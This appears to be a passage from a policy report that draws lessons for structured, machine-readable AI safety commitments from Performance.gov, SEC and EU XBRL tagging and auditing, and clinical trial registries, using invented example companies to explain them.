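One possible explanation is that hardly anyone wanted the data. OMB staff told GAO that most visitors to Performance.gov were federal agencies and employees. Congress, the other main audience, had already shown little interest in agencies' results. But people may have stayed away because the site was poor. In a 2013 usability test, people could not tell what the site was for, and a search for the National Institutes of Health brought up the National Science Foundation. It is also hard for people to show demand for data that isn't available.

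AI developers would start with a more interested audience than the agencies had. METR, Zhu and the Future of Life Institute already extract commitments from safety frameworks by hand or with language models, and could use structured records immediately. A voluntary format could start by covering the questions they already ask.

Performance.gov was also short of money. It was due to receive about $1.03 million from a government technology fund in fiscal year 2016, but GSA spent $700,000 of that on other things. Fees from 15 agencies provided another $795,000 a year. Staff said they had not fixed the problems found in the usability test because resources were limited. Cost would be a much weaker excuse for a frontier developer, which could easily afford these sums.

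The lack of a penalty probably matters more, though agencies' behaviour only partly fits this explanation. They carried out nearly all of GAO's recommendations to them, even though GAO cannot punish anyone. GAO does name the organisation responsible, say exactly what is missing and report again later. This worked less well on OMB, which both runs the system and has to follow its rules.

A voluntary format for AI companies would have no penalty either, and it would need someone to do GAO's job. That reviewer should be independent of both the companies and whoever maintains the format. It would also have to check that the information is machine-readable, or companies could publish all the right information in PDFs without being challenged.

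Changes of administration interrupted reporting. In 2017, after one change, GAO found that OMB had suspended quarterly updates on the previous administration's priority goals without explaining this on the site or telling readers where to find the final results. In 2019, OMB required agencies to report that year's results even for goals they were about to drop. After the change in January 2025, agencies revised their goals for the fiscal year already under way, and OMB excused them from reporting on any they had dropped. Software could have listed the dropped goals if they had had stable identifiers, but their results would still have been missing.

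Companies replace executives and rewrite their frameworks, much as governments change administrations. If a company keeps the only copy of its records, new management could remove the old commitments and the evidence that they existed. An archive outside the company's control would preserve that evidence.

Turnover cannot explain the missing format, because the president who had signed the Act was still in office in 2016, when OMB was telling small agencies to publish PDFs. More likely, the format was missing because no one specified one and no one faced a penalty for failing to use one. Both were true from the start, so which mattered more can't be determined from the agencies' record.

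The two causes are also connected. With no schema to cite, an agency and its critics could argue indefinitely over whether a searchable PDF was good enough. Even a regulator with the power to impose fines would have had to settle that argument first. An AI company that promised "machine-readable" safety reports could have the same argument with its critics. A promise to follow a named version of a public schema would be easy to test. US securities regulators did name a format, XBRL, when they required listed companies to tag their accounts, and they could enforce the requirement.

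## XBRL: tagging company accounts, errors and comparability

XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language) is a format for company accounts that gives each figure a label software can interpret. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, has required it since 2009. Thousands of companies have filed this way, so there is far more evidence about XBRL than about StratML. This evidence covers how accurately organisations label their own figures and whether the labels make companies easier to compare.

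### One figure, from the accounts to a query

Suppose Alder Stores, an invented US retailer, has revenue of $500 million in 2025. In its printed accounts this is a "500" in a table, and a reader needs the row heading, the column heading and a note saying "$ millions" to understand it. In XBRL, Alder reports the figure as a *fact* that includes all of this information. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

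```
<context id="FY2025">
  <identifier>0001234567</identifier>
  <startDate>2025-01-01</startDate>
  <endDate>2025-12-31</endDate>
</context>

<us-gaap:Revenues contextRef="FY2025" unitRef="USD">500000000</us-gaap:Revenues>
```

The fact has five parts:

| Part | Alder's entry |
|---|---|
| Item | `us-gaap:Revenues`, from the standard taxonomy for US accounting rules |
| Value | 500000000 |
| Unit | US dollars |
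| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2025 |
| Company | 0001234567, Alder's number in the SEC's filing system |

The taxonomy also records how items relate to each other. For example, a taxonomy can define gross profit as revenue minus the cost of goods sold, as Troshani and Rowbottom (2022) note in *Digital Corporate Reporting*, a survey of XBRL projects around the world. If Alder's three figures don't fit that definition, software can flag the mismatch.

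An analyst who wants to compare Alder with other companies can now request every fact with the item `us-gaap:Revenues`, the unit US dollars and the period 2025. This returns a list of companies and amounts, which the analyst can sort or combine with other items to calculate profit margins. The SEC provides the data for free, and Troshani and Rowbottom report that by 2019 about 85% of queries to its filing system were automated, whereas Performance.gov never had a comparable audience.

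The query finds only companies that used that exact item. A competitor that tagged its revenue with a narrower item, or with one of its own, will be missing from the list, and the analyst may not notice.

### The US mandate and the move to Inline XBRL

The SEC first required XBRL tagging from about 500 of the largest companies, for accounting periods ending on or after 15 June 2009. About 900 more joined a year later, and all other listed companies had to follow from June 2011. In its second year, a company also had to tag the amounts in the notes to its accounts, which raised the number of items to tag from about 300 to 3,000. During the first two years of filing, the SEC protected companies from legal liability for errors if they had made a good-faith effort and corrected each error within 24 hours of discovering it.

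At first, a company prepared its accounts for human readers and then tagged a separate copy for software. In 2018 the SEC adopted rules requiring Inline XBRL, which puts the tags inside the document that people read. SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2026) gives the compliance dates as June 2019 for the largest companies, June 2020 for the next group and June 2021 for everyone else. In Alder's report, the table cell for revenue would now contain:

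```
<ix:nonFraction name="us-gaap:Revenues" contextRef="FY2025"
    unitRef="USD" scale="6">500</ix:nonFraction>
```

A web browser displays "500". Software reads the same 500, multiplies it by a million because of `scale="6"`, and records $500 million. There is no second copy to fall out of date, but if Alder forgets the scale, people will still see 500 in a table headed "$ millions" while software records revenue of $500.

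Companies rarely tag their accounts unless they have to. Canada's regulators had accepted XBRL for more than a decade when Troshani and Rowbottom searched the country's filing system and found that only 25 companies had ever filed in it, none of them regularly. Australia had allowed XBRL since 2010, and no company had used it. Troshani and Rowbottom conclude that few companies join voluntary schemes unless they firmly expect a mandate to follow. A voluntary format for AI safety commitments may therefore attract few developers too.

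Cost doesn't seem to explain this reluctance well, at least among larger companies. In a 2018 survey of 1,032 smaller US companies, which the SEC cites, those that outsourced all the work paid a median of $2,500 a year. In a separate survey, mostly of Nasdaq-listed companies, the median was $7,500 per quarterly report. Even so, the SEC asked in a May 2026 proposal whether a class of smaller companies should be exempt, as XBRL US (2026) reported.

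### How many errors companies made

Companies tagged their accounts badly at first. Journal of Accountancy's *Avoiding Common Errors of XBRL Implementation* (2010) describes how three accounting professors checked annual reports from companies that had volunteered to use XBRL before the mandate. They checked 22 reports from 2006, then the 2008 reports of the 11 companies that had kept filing. In both years, almost all the companies had made significant errors that the mandatory rules would not have allowed.

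XBRL US, the consortium that developed the American taxonomy, then used a program to check about 3,400 mandatory filings submitted up to late September 2010, and found 18,695 mistakes. The filings held more than 1.6 million tagged facts, so just over 1% of the facts were wrong. That is between five and six mistakes per filing, and the program could not detect every kind. An investor who looked up one figure would probably have got a correct one, but a hedge fund that combined hundreds of figures from each company would have run into errors constantly.

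Du, Vasarhelyi and Zheng (2013), in *XBRL mandate*, found that companies made fewer errors as they gained practice. But according to the Journal of Accountancy, companies often used one year's file as the template for the next, so a wrongly chosen item could reappear every year until someone noticed it.

Three kinds of error keep coming up:

- *Wrong sign.* If Alder spends $20 million buying back its own shares, its cash flow statement shows (20), because money went out. The XBRL item is "payments to buy back shares", so the correct value is a positive 20 million. If an accountant copies the minus sign, software will record that Alder received the money. Posner, in *Staff Technical Observations on Review of XBRL Financial Statements*, reports that SEC staff found wrongly negative values to be the most common error of all.
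- *Wrong scale.* One company's annual report for fiscal year 2024 gave the market value of the shares held by outside investors as $78 million, but its tag said $78. SEC staff described the case in a notice republished by XBRL US (2025).
- *Wrong item.* The American taxonomy had about 17,000 items in 2010, including more than 50 for interest income and more than 20 for cash. An oil company might tag its stock of petroleum as "Inventory, Finished Goods" without noticing that the taxonomy has a separate item for petroleum.

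A wrong item is usually the hardest of the three errors to spot. An analyst might be suspicious of a large company whose shares are reported as worth $78 in total, but an interest income figure under the wrong heading still looks reasonable.

The most recent figures come from Europe, which has its own XBRL mandate. XBRL International's *ESMA takes stock of corporate reporting enforcement across the EEA* (2026) reports that national regulators examined the tagging in 613 companies' annual reports in 2025 and took action over 13% of them (about 80 companies). Most of these companies only had to correct their future filings. Common faults included tags that were wrong or too broad, figures tagged one way in the main statements and another way in the notes, and figures with no tag at all. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026) cautions that the rate does not apply to all European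 companies, because the regulators chose companies partly by risk. The rate also can't be compared with the American 1%, which is a share of facts rather than of companies.

In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) reviewed the 2024/25 reports of 30 listed companies and announced the results in FRC (2026). The full review, *Structured Digital Reporting*, lists earnings per share as one of the most common sources of error, typically because a company tagged 45 pence as £45.

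### Do language models make the tags unnecessary?

If AI can read the accounts directly, companies may not need to tag them. Researchers tested this on 5,000 US annual reports from 2014 to 2023, by asking AI models to find figures in different versions of the same filings. According to Lugo (2026), in *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds*, the models made these errors:

| Version of the filing | Error rate |
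|---|---|
| XBRL | 9.19% |
| Web page (HTML) | 15.75% |
| Plain text | 18.24% |

The models rarely invented figures. More often they took a real figure from the wrong line or misjudged its scale. XBRL almost eliminated the scale errors, because the tagged value is in dollars and the model doesn't have to find an "in thousands" note. This only helps if the company tagged the figure correctly. In the $78 million case the tag was wrong, but a model might have found the right figure by reading the page.

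The researchers had circulated the paper by September 2025. Models have improved a lot since then, so error rates are probably lower today, but XBRL may still have an advantage. When the researchers repeated the test with a newer version of Google's Gemini, it made more mistakes than the older version in some areas, especially with web pages.

### The extension problem

The standard taxonomy can't include everything that every company might report, so a company can create its own item, called an *extension* or custom tag. The SEC allows this only if no appropriate standard item exists. A company can't create an extension just because it prefers a different name for an item, since XBRL lets it display the standard item under its own wording.

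Suppose Alder has a competitor, Birch, with the same revenue and costs. Each company spends $100 million on offices, managers and marketing, and $30 million on customer support. Alder includes customer support in the standard item "selling, general and administrative expense" (SG&A). Birch shows it on a separate line, finds no standard item for it and creates its own, `birch:CustomerSupport`.

| | Alder | Birch |
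|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $500m | $500m |
| SG&A (standard item) | $130m | $100m |
| `birch:CustomerSupport` (extension) | – | $30m |
| SG&A as a share of revenue | 26% | 20% |

A program that ranks retailers by SG&A will show Birch as the leaner company, although the two spend the same amount. XBRL did not create this difference, which also appears in the printed accounts. But a person reading Birch's accounts would see the customer support line just below SG&A and could add the two figures. The program leaves out the $30 million because it has no definition of `birch:CustomerSupport` that would let it relate the tag to SG&A. AI developers that define their own risk thresholds create the same difficulty for anyone comparing them.

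Many extensions are unnecessary. The Journal of Accountancy describes accountants who didn't find the right standard item and made a new one, or who made several for the same amount because it appeared in several statements. Preferred dividends, for example, can appear in three places in the accounts, and one standard item covers all three.

The SEC staff's *U.S. GAAP* (2024), a series of notes that goes back to 2014, tracks the share of custom tags in annual reports. The average for all companies fell slowly from 20% in 2014 to 17% in 2019. In 2020 it rose in every size group, to between 19% and 21%. In 2024 it fell in every group except the largest companies, where it was flat. Fifteen years into the mandate, companies were still creating custom tags, whether or not they needed them.

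Some users of the data put the share higher. CFA Institute's *For The EU* (2021), by an association of investment professionals, mentions reports of about 30%. The SEC counts only line items, not other kinds of custom tag, which may explain part of the gap. The CFA Institute complains mainly about the work involved, because analysts can automate comparing a standard item across companies but have to interpret each extension by hand.

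A regulator could ban extensions, and some do. Birch would then have to put customer support under a standard item, probably SG&A, and the ranking would be correct. But investors could no longer see from the tags how much Birch spends on customer support, and a company with an unusual business would have to choose a wrong label. Troshani and Rowbottom therefore expect regulators to settle on a compromise, in which companies use standard items where they can and link any extension to the standard taxonomy.

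### How researchers measure comparability

Two companies have comparable accounts if similar events in their businesses produce similar figures. de Franco, Kothari and Verdi (2011), in *The Benefits of Financial Statement Comparability*, turned this idea into a widely used measure. They treat a company's stock return as a rough sign of what has happened to the business, and use sixteen quarters of data to estimate how its reported earnings respond. The result is a straight line for each company. With invented numbers, and earnings as a percentage of the company's market value, the lines might be:

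```
Alder:  earnings = 2 + 0.1 × return
Birch:  earnings = 2 + 0.3 × return
```

The next step is to put Alder's returns into both lines. In a quarter when Alder's shares return 10%, its own line predicts earnings of 3 and Birch's predicts 5, a difference of 2. In a quarter when the shares lose 5%, the predictions are 1.5 and 0.5, a difference of 1. The comparability score is the negative of the average difference, here −1.5. A score of zero would mean that the two accounting systems turn the same events into the same earnings. De Franco and colleagues found that companies with more comparable accounts had more analysts following them and more accurate analyst forecasts.

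This calculation doesn't need tags, so researchers can apply it to years before the mandate. For the same reason, two companies could choose quite different tags and still score well.

*An XBRL-Based Measure of Financial Statement Comparability* uses the tags to measure how far companies in the same industry report the same accounting concepts. In a simple version, if Alder reported ten items and Birch reported the same ten plus its extension, they would share ten of eleven items, or 91%. Companies with more overlap were less likely to have to correct their accounts later, and showed fewer signs of managing their earnings through accounting choices. Because there were no tags before the mandate, this measure can't show whether the mandate made accounts more comparable.

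### Did the mandate make accounts more comparable?

*Effects of the SEC's XBRL mandate on financial reporting comparability* (Dhole, Lobo and colleagues, 2015), the best-known study with a negative result, found that US companies' financial statements became less comparable in the first years after the mandate. In those years, companies that used more extensions had less comparable statements.

Dhole and colleagues also looked at individual costs. SG&A became less comparable, while the comparability of depreciation, the cost of equipment wearing out, did not change. They relate this difference to how much discretion companies have in measuring each item. SG&A is a broad category, and companies can reasonably disagree about what belongs in it, as Alder and Birch do.

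Extensions could be a symptom of low comparability as well as a cause, because a company with an unusual business needs more of them and would be hard to compare with others under any system. Dhole and colleagues also studied a period when companies were still learning to tag, so their results may not describe the mandate's later effects.

Yang, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *Impact of XBRL on financial statement structural comparability*, reached the opposite conclusion about the same mandate, finding a significant and consistent improvement in comparability. Both studies are about the United States, so the country can't explain the difference, which more likely comes from what they measured. Yang and colleagues compared the structure of financial statements. Dhole and colleagues' results for SG&A and depreciation suggest that the amounts under each heading matter too. Both findings could be true.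 If Alder and Birch both adopted the standard headings, their accounts would look more alike, even if they still put different costs under SG&A.

Evidence from other countries is more favourable, but it concerns reporting quality in general rather than comparability. *Impact of XBRL adoption on financial reporting quality* (Tawiah and Borgi, 2022) covers 98 countries from 2005 to 2018 and finds that reporting quality was higher in those that had adopted XBRL. The relationship was stronger in developing countries, perhaps because their reporting had more room to improve. The paper counts a country as an adopter if it required XBRL for any class of company, even just banks, so the result shows little about how tagging affected a typical listed company.

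In *Reimagining Financial Reporting*, Alzeer, Ramakrishnan and Che Hashim reviewed 155 articles and found mixed results for XBRL generally, including better-informed markets but also more complex reporting and higher costs for small firms. A shared taxonomy probably made the layout of accounts more uniform fairly quickly. It is still unclear whether it made the amounts more comparable, particularly for items that companies can define broadly or replace with their own.

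### Validation rules

Companies can catch some tagging errors by testing their files before they submit them. A committee of XBRL US writes free validation rules for these tests. The SEC describes one rule that flags negative values for items that can only be zero or positive. It would catch Alder's mistake over its share buyback if it covered that item.

The first set of rules seems to have worked well. XBRL US's *Success Builds Momentum to Enact Additional Rules and Improve Element Selection Process* (2016) reports that the errors those rules covered fell by 64% between the first quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2016, with falls of 70% among the largest companies and 60% among smaller ones. XBRL US was assessing its own rules, and companies were already improving with practice, so the rules may not explain the whole fall. But practice alone seems unlikely to explain such a large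 fall in one year, since companies had already been filing for at least three years. XBRL US has kept adding rules, and opened version 30 for public comment in May 2026 (XBRL US, 2026).

Companies can ignore warnings, and the FRC found that some British companies had left errors and warnings unaddressed. The CFA Institute complained in 2021 that US companies faced no real consequences for poor data. According to XBRL US (2026), the SEC's system has suspended filings with incorrect or incomplete filing-fee data since 16 March 2026, where it previously only issued a warning. The change does not apply to the accounts.

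The rules would also miss some errors even if they were enforced more strictly. If Alder picks the wrong one of the 50 items for interest income, the value can still have the right sign and scale and add up to the right total. To catch the error, someone has to compare the item's definition with what Alder earned, which is one reason the CFA Institute wants auditors to check the tags.

### Tying extensions to standard items

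European regulators require a company that creates an extension in its main financial statements to link it to the standard item with the closest wider meaning, a rule called *anchoring*. XBRL International, which maintains the XBRL standard, gives the example of an airline that reports "flight equipment". The European taxonomy has no such item, so the airline links its extension to "property, plant and equipment" rather than to the even wider "non-current assets".

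A company must link an extension that combines several standard items both to a broader item and to the items it combines. For example, a company that reports "share capital and share premium" as one figure must link it to owners' equity and to the separate standard items for share capital and share premium. A subtotal of other lines in the same statement needs no link, and neither do detailed extensions that a company chooses to add in the notes.

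If Birch reported under a similar rule and linked `birch:CustomerSupport` to SG&A, an analyst's program could add the $30 million to the $100 million and get the same total as for Alder. Investors could still see what Birch spends on customer support.

Anchors also help the people who maintain the taxonomy. In a sample of 3,100 European reports from 2021, XBRL International's *Enhancing Comparability with Anchoring* (2024) counted more than 900 extensions linked to "Equity". When the organisation's specialists grouped these by similar wording, "hybrid capital", a mixture of debt and equity, kept appearing. If many companies need the same extension, the maintainers can consider making it a standard item so that companies no longer have to invent their own. These counts do not measure how much more comparable the accounts became.

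The benefit depends on how carefully companies choose their anchors. The FRC found that British companies generally link their extensions, but often to items that are too broad or don't quite fit. Birch could link customer support to "operating expenses", which includes many costs besides SG&A. The analyst's program then could not determine whether the $30 million belongs in SG&A. Software can confirm that Birch supplied an anchor, but only someone who understands Birch's costs can see that a closer one was available.

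## XBRL and auditing: who checks the tagged data

Auditors are well placed to catch the tagging errors that software misses, because they already know what a company earned and spent. If the company is listed in the European Union, its auditors must give an opinion on the tags, but if it is listed in the United States, they only have to examine the accounts.

### True accounts and accurate tags

An investor who downloads Alder's revenue of $500 million is relying on two things: that Alder earned that amount, and that the tag matches the printed accounts. Either can be wrong while the other is right:

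| | Tagged as $500 million | Tagged as $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Alder earned $500 million | Accounts true, tag right | Accounts true, tag wrong |
| Alder earned $450 million and invented the rest | Accounts false, tag right | Accounts false, tag wrong |

An auditor tests whether the accounts are true by checking them against evidence such as contracts, bank statements and stock counts. The auditor then publishes a formal opinion, which is a form of *assurance*. The opinion is not a guarantee, because auditors examine samples and look only for *material* errors, meaning those large or important enough to affect a reader's decisions.

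Checking a tag takes much less work than auditing the figure. A reviewer compares the tag with the printed figure and with the definition in the taxonomy, and doesn't need to verify Alder's sales.

### United States: the company answers for its tags

The US tagging rule makes the company responsible for accuracy. The version in force in August 2026 (eCFR, *Interactive Data File submissions*) requires every tagged item to reflect the same information as the filing itself. The company may not change, delete or summarise anything, and must choose a tag whose definition fits.

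Companies do not have to get outside assurance on their XBRL tags, and the executives who certify a company's reports do not have to certify the tags. The SEC took this position in 2009 and kept it when it adopted Inline XBRL (Federal Register, 2018). Tagging does count as part of a company's disclosure controls, its internal procedures for reporting correctly. The SEC's June 2026 review of what tagging costs companies covers staff time, software and outside tagging services but no audit of the tags, which is consistent with the 2018 position.

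Many commenters on the SEC's 2018 rules wanted assurance on tagged data. Several accounting firms recommended it, and the CFA Institute reported that 77% of the members who answered its survey wanted it. Workiva, which sells reporting software, argued that no one can audit tags, because choosing one is subjective and no accounting standards apply. This concern is reasonable for some tags, since two competent accountants might disagree about which interest income tag fits best. They would still agree on clear errors, such as $500 million tagged as $500.

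The accounting firms also warned of an "expectations gap". With Inline XBRL, the audited figures and the unaudited tags are in the same document, so readers may assume that the audit covers both. The SEC decided not to require an explanation, though a company may add a note on the extent of its auditor's involvement.

### European Union: auditors give a second opinion

Companies listed in the EU publish their annual reports in the European Single Electronic Format (ESEF), which uses Inline XBRL for a group's combined accounts. The European Commission's *Commission Interpretative Communication on the preparation, audit and publication* (2020) explains why auditors have to check the tags. EU law already required auditors to state whether accounts comply with relevant legal requirements, which include the ESEF rules. The Commission added that investors should have the same protection whether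 they read a scanned page or structured data. A company's board remains responsible for the tags, as in the United States.

Guidelines from CEAOB (2021), a committee of European audit regulators, describe the work:

1. If the auditor examined the accounts in another format first, the auditor confirms that the ESEF file matches that version.
2. The auditor confirms that every number in the main statements that needs a tag has one.
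3. The auditor selects tags to examine, concentrating on those most likely to contain a serious error. For each, the auditor checks details such as the date, currency and scale, and whether the company used the standard item with the closest meaning.
4. If the company created extensions, the auditor checks that it had grounds to do so and linked them to the right standard items.

The auditor gives an opinion on the format, separate from the opinion on the accounts. The auditor can conclude that the accounts comply with ESEF, comply except in stated respects, or do not comply. An auditor without enough evidence has to say so and give the reasons.

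An auditor can give an opinion that the accounts comply even if some tags are wrong. Auditors must not overlook a missing tag in the main statements, however small the number, but they judge a wrong tag by whether the error is material. Alder's auditor should object if the company tagged its revenue as $500, but might never examine the tag on a small amount of interest, even if Alder had chosen a slightly wrong item for it.

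Auditors still had this role for the 2025 annual reports, which companies published in 2026. ESMA (2025) addressed its recommendations for those reports, including those on ESEF, to both companies and auditors. Regulators were still working to improve the quality of tagged data in May 2026, according to *EU financial watchdog highlights stricter corporate reporting oversight* (Cyprus Mail, 2026).

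Regulators found in 2025 that European companies were still making tagging mistakes despite these opinions. Some of the mistakes may have been too small to affect the opinions, so they don't show that the opinions are useless. To measure the benefit, someone would have to compare similar companies with and without assurance on their tags.

### Did tagging make audits faster or cheaper?

Auditors may also benefit from using tagged data. They look for suspicious figures by comparing a client's accounts with those from earlier years and those of similar companies. Suppose Alder's unpaid customer bills rise from 10% of its revenue to 18%, while those of other retailers stay near 10%. Alder may have recorded sales that never happened, so the auditor would examine those bills more closely. If all the retailers tag their accounts, software can assemble the comparison without anyone copying figures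 by hand.

In *The Effect of the SEC's XBRL Mandate on Audit Report Lags*, Eshleman, Amin and Feng (2017) tested whether audits became quicker. They measured the *audit report lag*, the number of days from the end of the financial year to the auditor's report, for companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and smaller listed American companies.

One of their methods was a *difference-in-differences* comparison, which separates the effect of a rule from changes that affect everyone. For example, if the lag fell by three days among companies that had started tagging and by one day among similar companies that had not, the estimated effect of tagging would be two days.

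Lags fell after companies adopted XBRL, by 0.4% to 3.4% depending on the method, or 0.21 to 1.93 days out of a typical lag of about 55 days. The fall was concentrated among companies with strong internal controls and no earlier experience of XBRL. It continued in later years, which suggests that people were learning to use the data or that the tags were improving.

Eshleman and his colleagues also found that audit fees were lower with XBRL, and interpret this as a sign that auditors were working more efficiently. The SEC cites a 2014 study by Shan and Troshani that also found lower fees, but says only that companies have benefited from lower fees and faster reports "in some instances". It also cites a 2018 study by Du and Wu, which found that reporting times fell among larger companies that used XBRL but not among the smallest.

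The difference between large and small companies casts doubt on quicker comparisons as the main cause. An auditor can search tagged data for a small retailer's competitors as easily as for a large one's, so small companies should have benefited too. Du and Wu suggest instead that larger companies had updated their own accounting systems. Strong internal controls could matter for a similar reason, since well-kept books are easier to audit. Quicker comparisons and updated systems may both have played a part, but the effect is small.

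Any saving must also be weighed against the work of tagging. SEC staff estimate that tagging takes a company's own employees 53 hours per filing. XBRL US surveyed 26 companies and put the figure at about 22 hours.

These savings may not carry over to Europe, where auditors have the extra work of checking their clients' tags. American auditors can use tagged data without having to do this.

### What companies changed once their data was searchable

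American companies seem to have published more figures in the notes to their accounts when they had to tag the detailed amounts there, according to a 2019 study by Elizabeth Blankespoor that the SEC cites. The SEC's explanation is that tagging made the accounts easier to analyse, so more people monitored companies, and companies responded with more quantitative disclosure, although closer scrutiny might have been expected to make them disclose less. More figures are not always more informative, because a company can split one total into several parts that are of little use to investors.

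The SEC also cites evidence that the mandate reduced *earnings management*, the use of accounting choices to make profits look better or steadier than they are. For example, Alder has to estimate how much of the money its customers owe will never be paid. If it lowers that estimate from $5 million to $2 million, its reported profit rises by $3 million, although nothing about its business has changed. With tagged accounts, an analyst can compare Alder's estimate with those of every other retailer that reports one.

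Jeong-Bon Kim and colleagues found in a 2019 study that earnings management fell after companies under the American mandate adopted XBRL. Researchers can't observe an accountant's motives, so such studies generally estimate what a company's profits would be under normal accounting choices and treat the difference from its reported profits as a sign of manipulation. A fall in one kind of earnings management does not prove that companies became more honest overall, because they could have switched to methods that are harder to see in the accounts, such as postponing repairs until January to raise this year's profit.

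Both findings are consistent with people watching the data, but it's less clear how widely investors benefited at first. *Financial Reporting in XBRL* (Fradeani, Panizzolo and Metushi, 2016) describes two conflicting studies of US companies. One found that in the first year, investors in companies using XBRL had more reason to fear trading against someone better informed. The other found that XBRL narrowed the gap between those with more information and those with less. Investors who already had the software and skills to use tagged data may have benefited most early on.

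### Italy: easier to compare, but not more to read

Italy's XBRL mandate, by contrast, covers almost a million unlisted companies, most of them small. They had tagged their main statements since 2009, and in 2015 they had to start using XBRL for the notes as well. Some accountants expected companies to use the taxonomy as a checklist and notice information they had been leaving out.

Avallone, Ramassa and Roncagliolo (2016), in *XBRL Extension to the Financial Statement Notes*, interviewed 13 Italian accountants about the use of XBRL for the notes. They thought the notes had become easier to compare but did not disclose more data. Some information had become harder to include. For example, the taxonomy had no place for a cash flow statement, which Italian accounting standards encouraged companies to prepare. The taxonomy also did not work well as a checklist, because a file could pass validation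 with compulsory tables left empty.

Fradeani and colleagues examined 600,000 sets of accounts to see which parts of the taxonomy companies used, and 10,000 to see how they adapted it. Italian companies could not create extensions, but they could write free text or put their own tables inside blocks of text. People could read these tables, but software could not process the figures. Companies preferred these text blocks to the taxonomy's standard tables, which suggests that the standard tables did not suit them well.

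The filings give a slightly better picture of disclosure than the interviews do. Companies that were allowed to file shorter accounts sometimes added tables meant for full accounts, which Fradeani and colleagues count as voluntary disclosure. But they examined the first year of the new format and did not compare it with the companies' earlier accounts, so the companies may have moved information they already disclosed into the new tables. The interviews also took place in the first year, and covered the people who prepare accounts rather than those who use them.

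The Italian results are consistent with Blankespoor's. The companies she studied had investors and analysts who might reward fuller disclosure, and the companies could create tags for anything the taxonomy lacked. Most small Italian companies had no such investors or analysts and could not create their own tags. Software therefore probably does not lead companies to disclose more unless someone wants the information and the format allows them to report it.

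### The institutions behind the figures

Structured accounts are useful for checking companies partly because, before tagging began, listed companies already had audited books, legal liability for false statements and a regulator that could investigate. The tags let investors more quickly search figures they already had some reason to believe.

SEC staff used machine-readable data in an investigation that led to a 2023 case against Grupo Aval, a Colombian financial group, and one of its companies. They also used it in an investigation of companies' cybersecurity disclosures, which led to charges against four companies in October 2024. The SEC says the alleged violations would have been much harder to detect and pursue without such data. It doesn't explain what the data revealed, and its investigators also used traditional methods. Software can find what every company has told investors about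 cyberattacks, but to prove that a statement was misleading, investigators need evidence from inside the company, which the SEC can demand by law.

The research only partly supports the argument. Tagging benefited auditing most at companies with strong internal controls, as one would expect if tags depend on good records. In Italy, where unlisted companies often left even compulsory information out of their notes, accountants did not report fuller disclosure after tags were added. But the Italian taxonomy was also unusually rigid, which could also explain this.

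Tawiah and Borgi, however, found that XBRL had a stronger link with reporting quality in developing countries, where auditors and regulators are often weaker. Tagging may therefore help most where oversight is poor, perhaps because it makes a regulator's limited staff more productive. But a regulator had still required those companies to use XBRL, so the study doesn't show what tagging achieves without institutional oversight. The American studies can't show this either, because the companies in them had auditors and a regulator both before and after they started tagging.

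The American evidence shows that assurance on the tags is not essential. Investors and regulators found the data useful despite occasional tagging errors, even though no auditor had to check it. Anyone who doubted a tag could compare it with the audited figure in the same filing.

In a few cases, software can do the whole check. Companies pay the SEC a fee when they register shares for sale, and they tag the amounts used to calculate it. The SEC's filing system can often check the calculation automatically, because the fee follows a formula and the filing contains the inputs. Software could check a safety commitment with a numerical limit in the same way, provided that the reported test score is accurate.

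Regulators also stop companies from responding to scrutiny by reporting less. Even if analysts start searching for Alder's revenue, Alder must keep publishing it, because securities law requires the figure and the tagging rule doesn't change what the accounts must contain. But regulators can relax reporting requirements. In 2026, the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter. According to XBRL International's *SEC proposes option for semi-annual reporting*, a company that chose this option would file one tagged interim report a year instead of three.

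AI developers have far more freedom to decide what they promise and which results they publish than companies filing financial reports do. They could still copy the European arrangement and pay a reviewer to confirm that each structured record matches the system card. The reviewer would catch a test score copied incorrectly, but would need the logs of every attempt to detect that the developer had published only the best of ten scores. When auditors doubt a company's revenue, they can ask its bank and customers, who keep their own records of the same payments. A safety test that a developer runs on its own computers may have no second set of records.

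## Clinical trial registries: comparing promised outcomes with reported ones

Medical researchers, like AI developers, run their own tests and choose which results to publish. If a trial compares a drug that does nothing with a placebo on ten unrelated measures, there is a 40% chance that at least one measure will show a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. Researchers who publish only that measure can make the drug look effective.

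In a trial, an *outcome* is anything the researchers measure, such as blood pressure or deaths. *Outcome switching* means reporting different outcomes from the planned ones without saying so. To make switching visible, researchers enter the planned outcomes in a public registry before the trial starts and later add the results to the same record.

Of the systems governments have tried, clinical trial registration is the closest to a safety commitment. Companies that file in XBRL report figures they never promised, and US agencies often put their targets and results in separate PDFs. Researchers who register a trial commit, in set fields, to a particular test by a particular date. But they commit only to measuring an outcome such as blood pressure, not to lowering it, whereas xAI's limit on dishonesty also committed the company to a result.

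### One trial from registration to results

The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 and held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024. Suppose that Rowan, an invented company, wants to test a blood pressure drug on 400 people. Simplified, its entry might look like this:

```
primary_outcome:          Change in systolic blood pressure
  time_frame:             12 weeks after first dose
secondary_outcome:        Number of people who have a stroke
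  time_frame:             1 year after first dose
enrollment:               400
start_date:               2024-03-04
primary_completion_date:  2025-02-28 (anticipated)
```

The *primary outcome* is the outcome Rowan will mainly use to judge the drug. The *time frame* matters because a drug might lower blood pressure at 6 weeks but not at 12, and without a fixed date Rowan could report whichever looked better. The *primary completion date* is the day of the last participant's final measurement for the primary outcome. Rowan has to replace the anticipated date with the actual one within 30 days of primary completion, according to Florida State University's *Clinical Trial Registration Data Elements*.

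The results go into tables in the same record. The tables must include how many people started and finished in each group, their age and sex, a summary for every planned primary and secondary outcome, and all serious adverse events (Zarin, 2018). Rowan must also upload the full protocol, which describes how it planned to run the trial. Staff at the National Library of Medicine, which maintains the registry, review the results for quality.

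The registry keeps old versions of every entry. If Rowan changes the time frame from 12 weeks to 6 in November 2024, anyone can open the March version and see that the change came after the trial began. The old versions do not show whether Rowan had looked at the data before making the change.

### The duty to report and the penalties

A 2007 law made registration and reporting compulsory for many trials of drugs and medical devices, and detailed rules took effect in January 2017. The organisation responsible for a trial, usually its *sponsor*, must register it within 21 days of enrolling the first participant and submit results within a year of the primary completion date. Rowan's results would be due on 28 February 2026. A sponsor seeking approval for a new product or a new use can delay submitting results for up to two more years.

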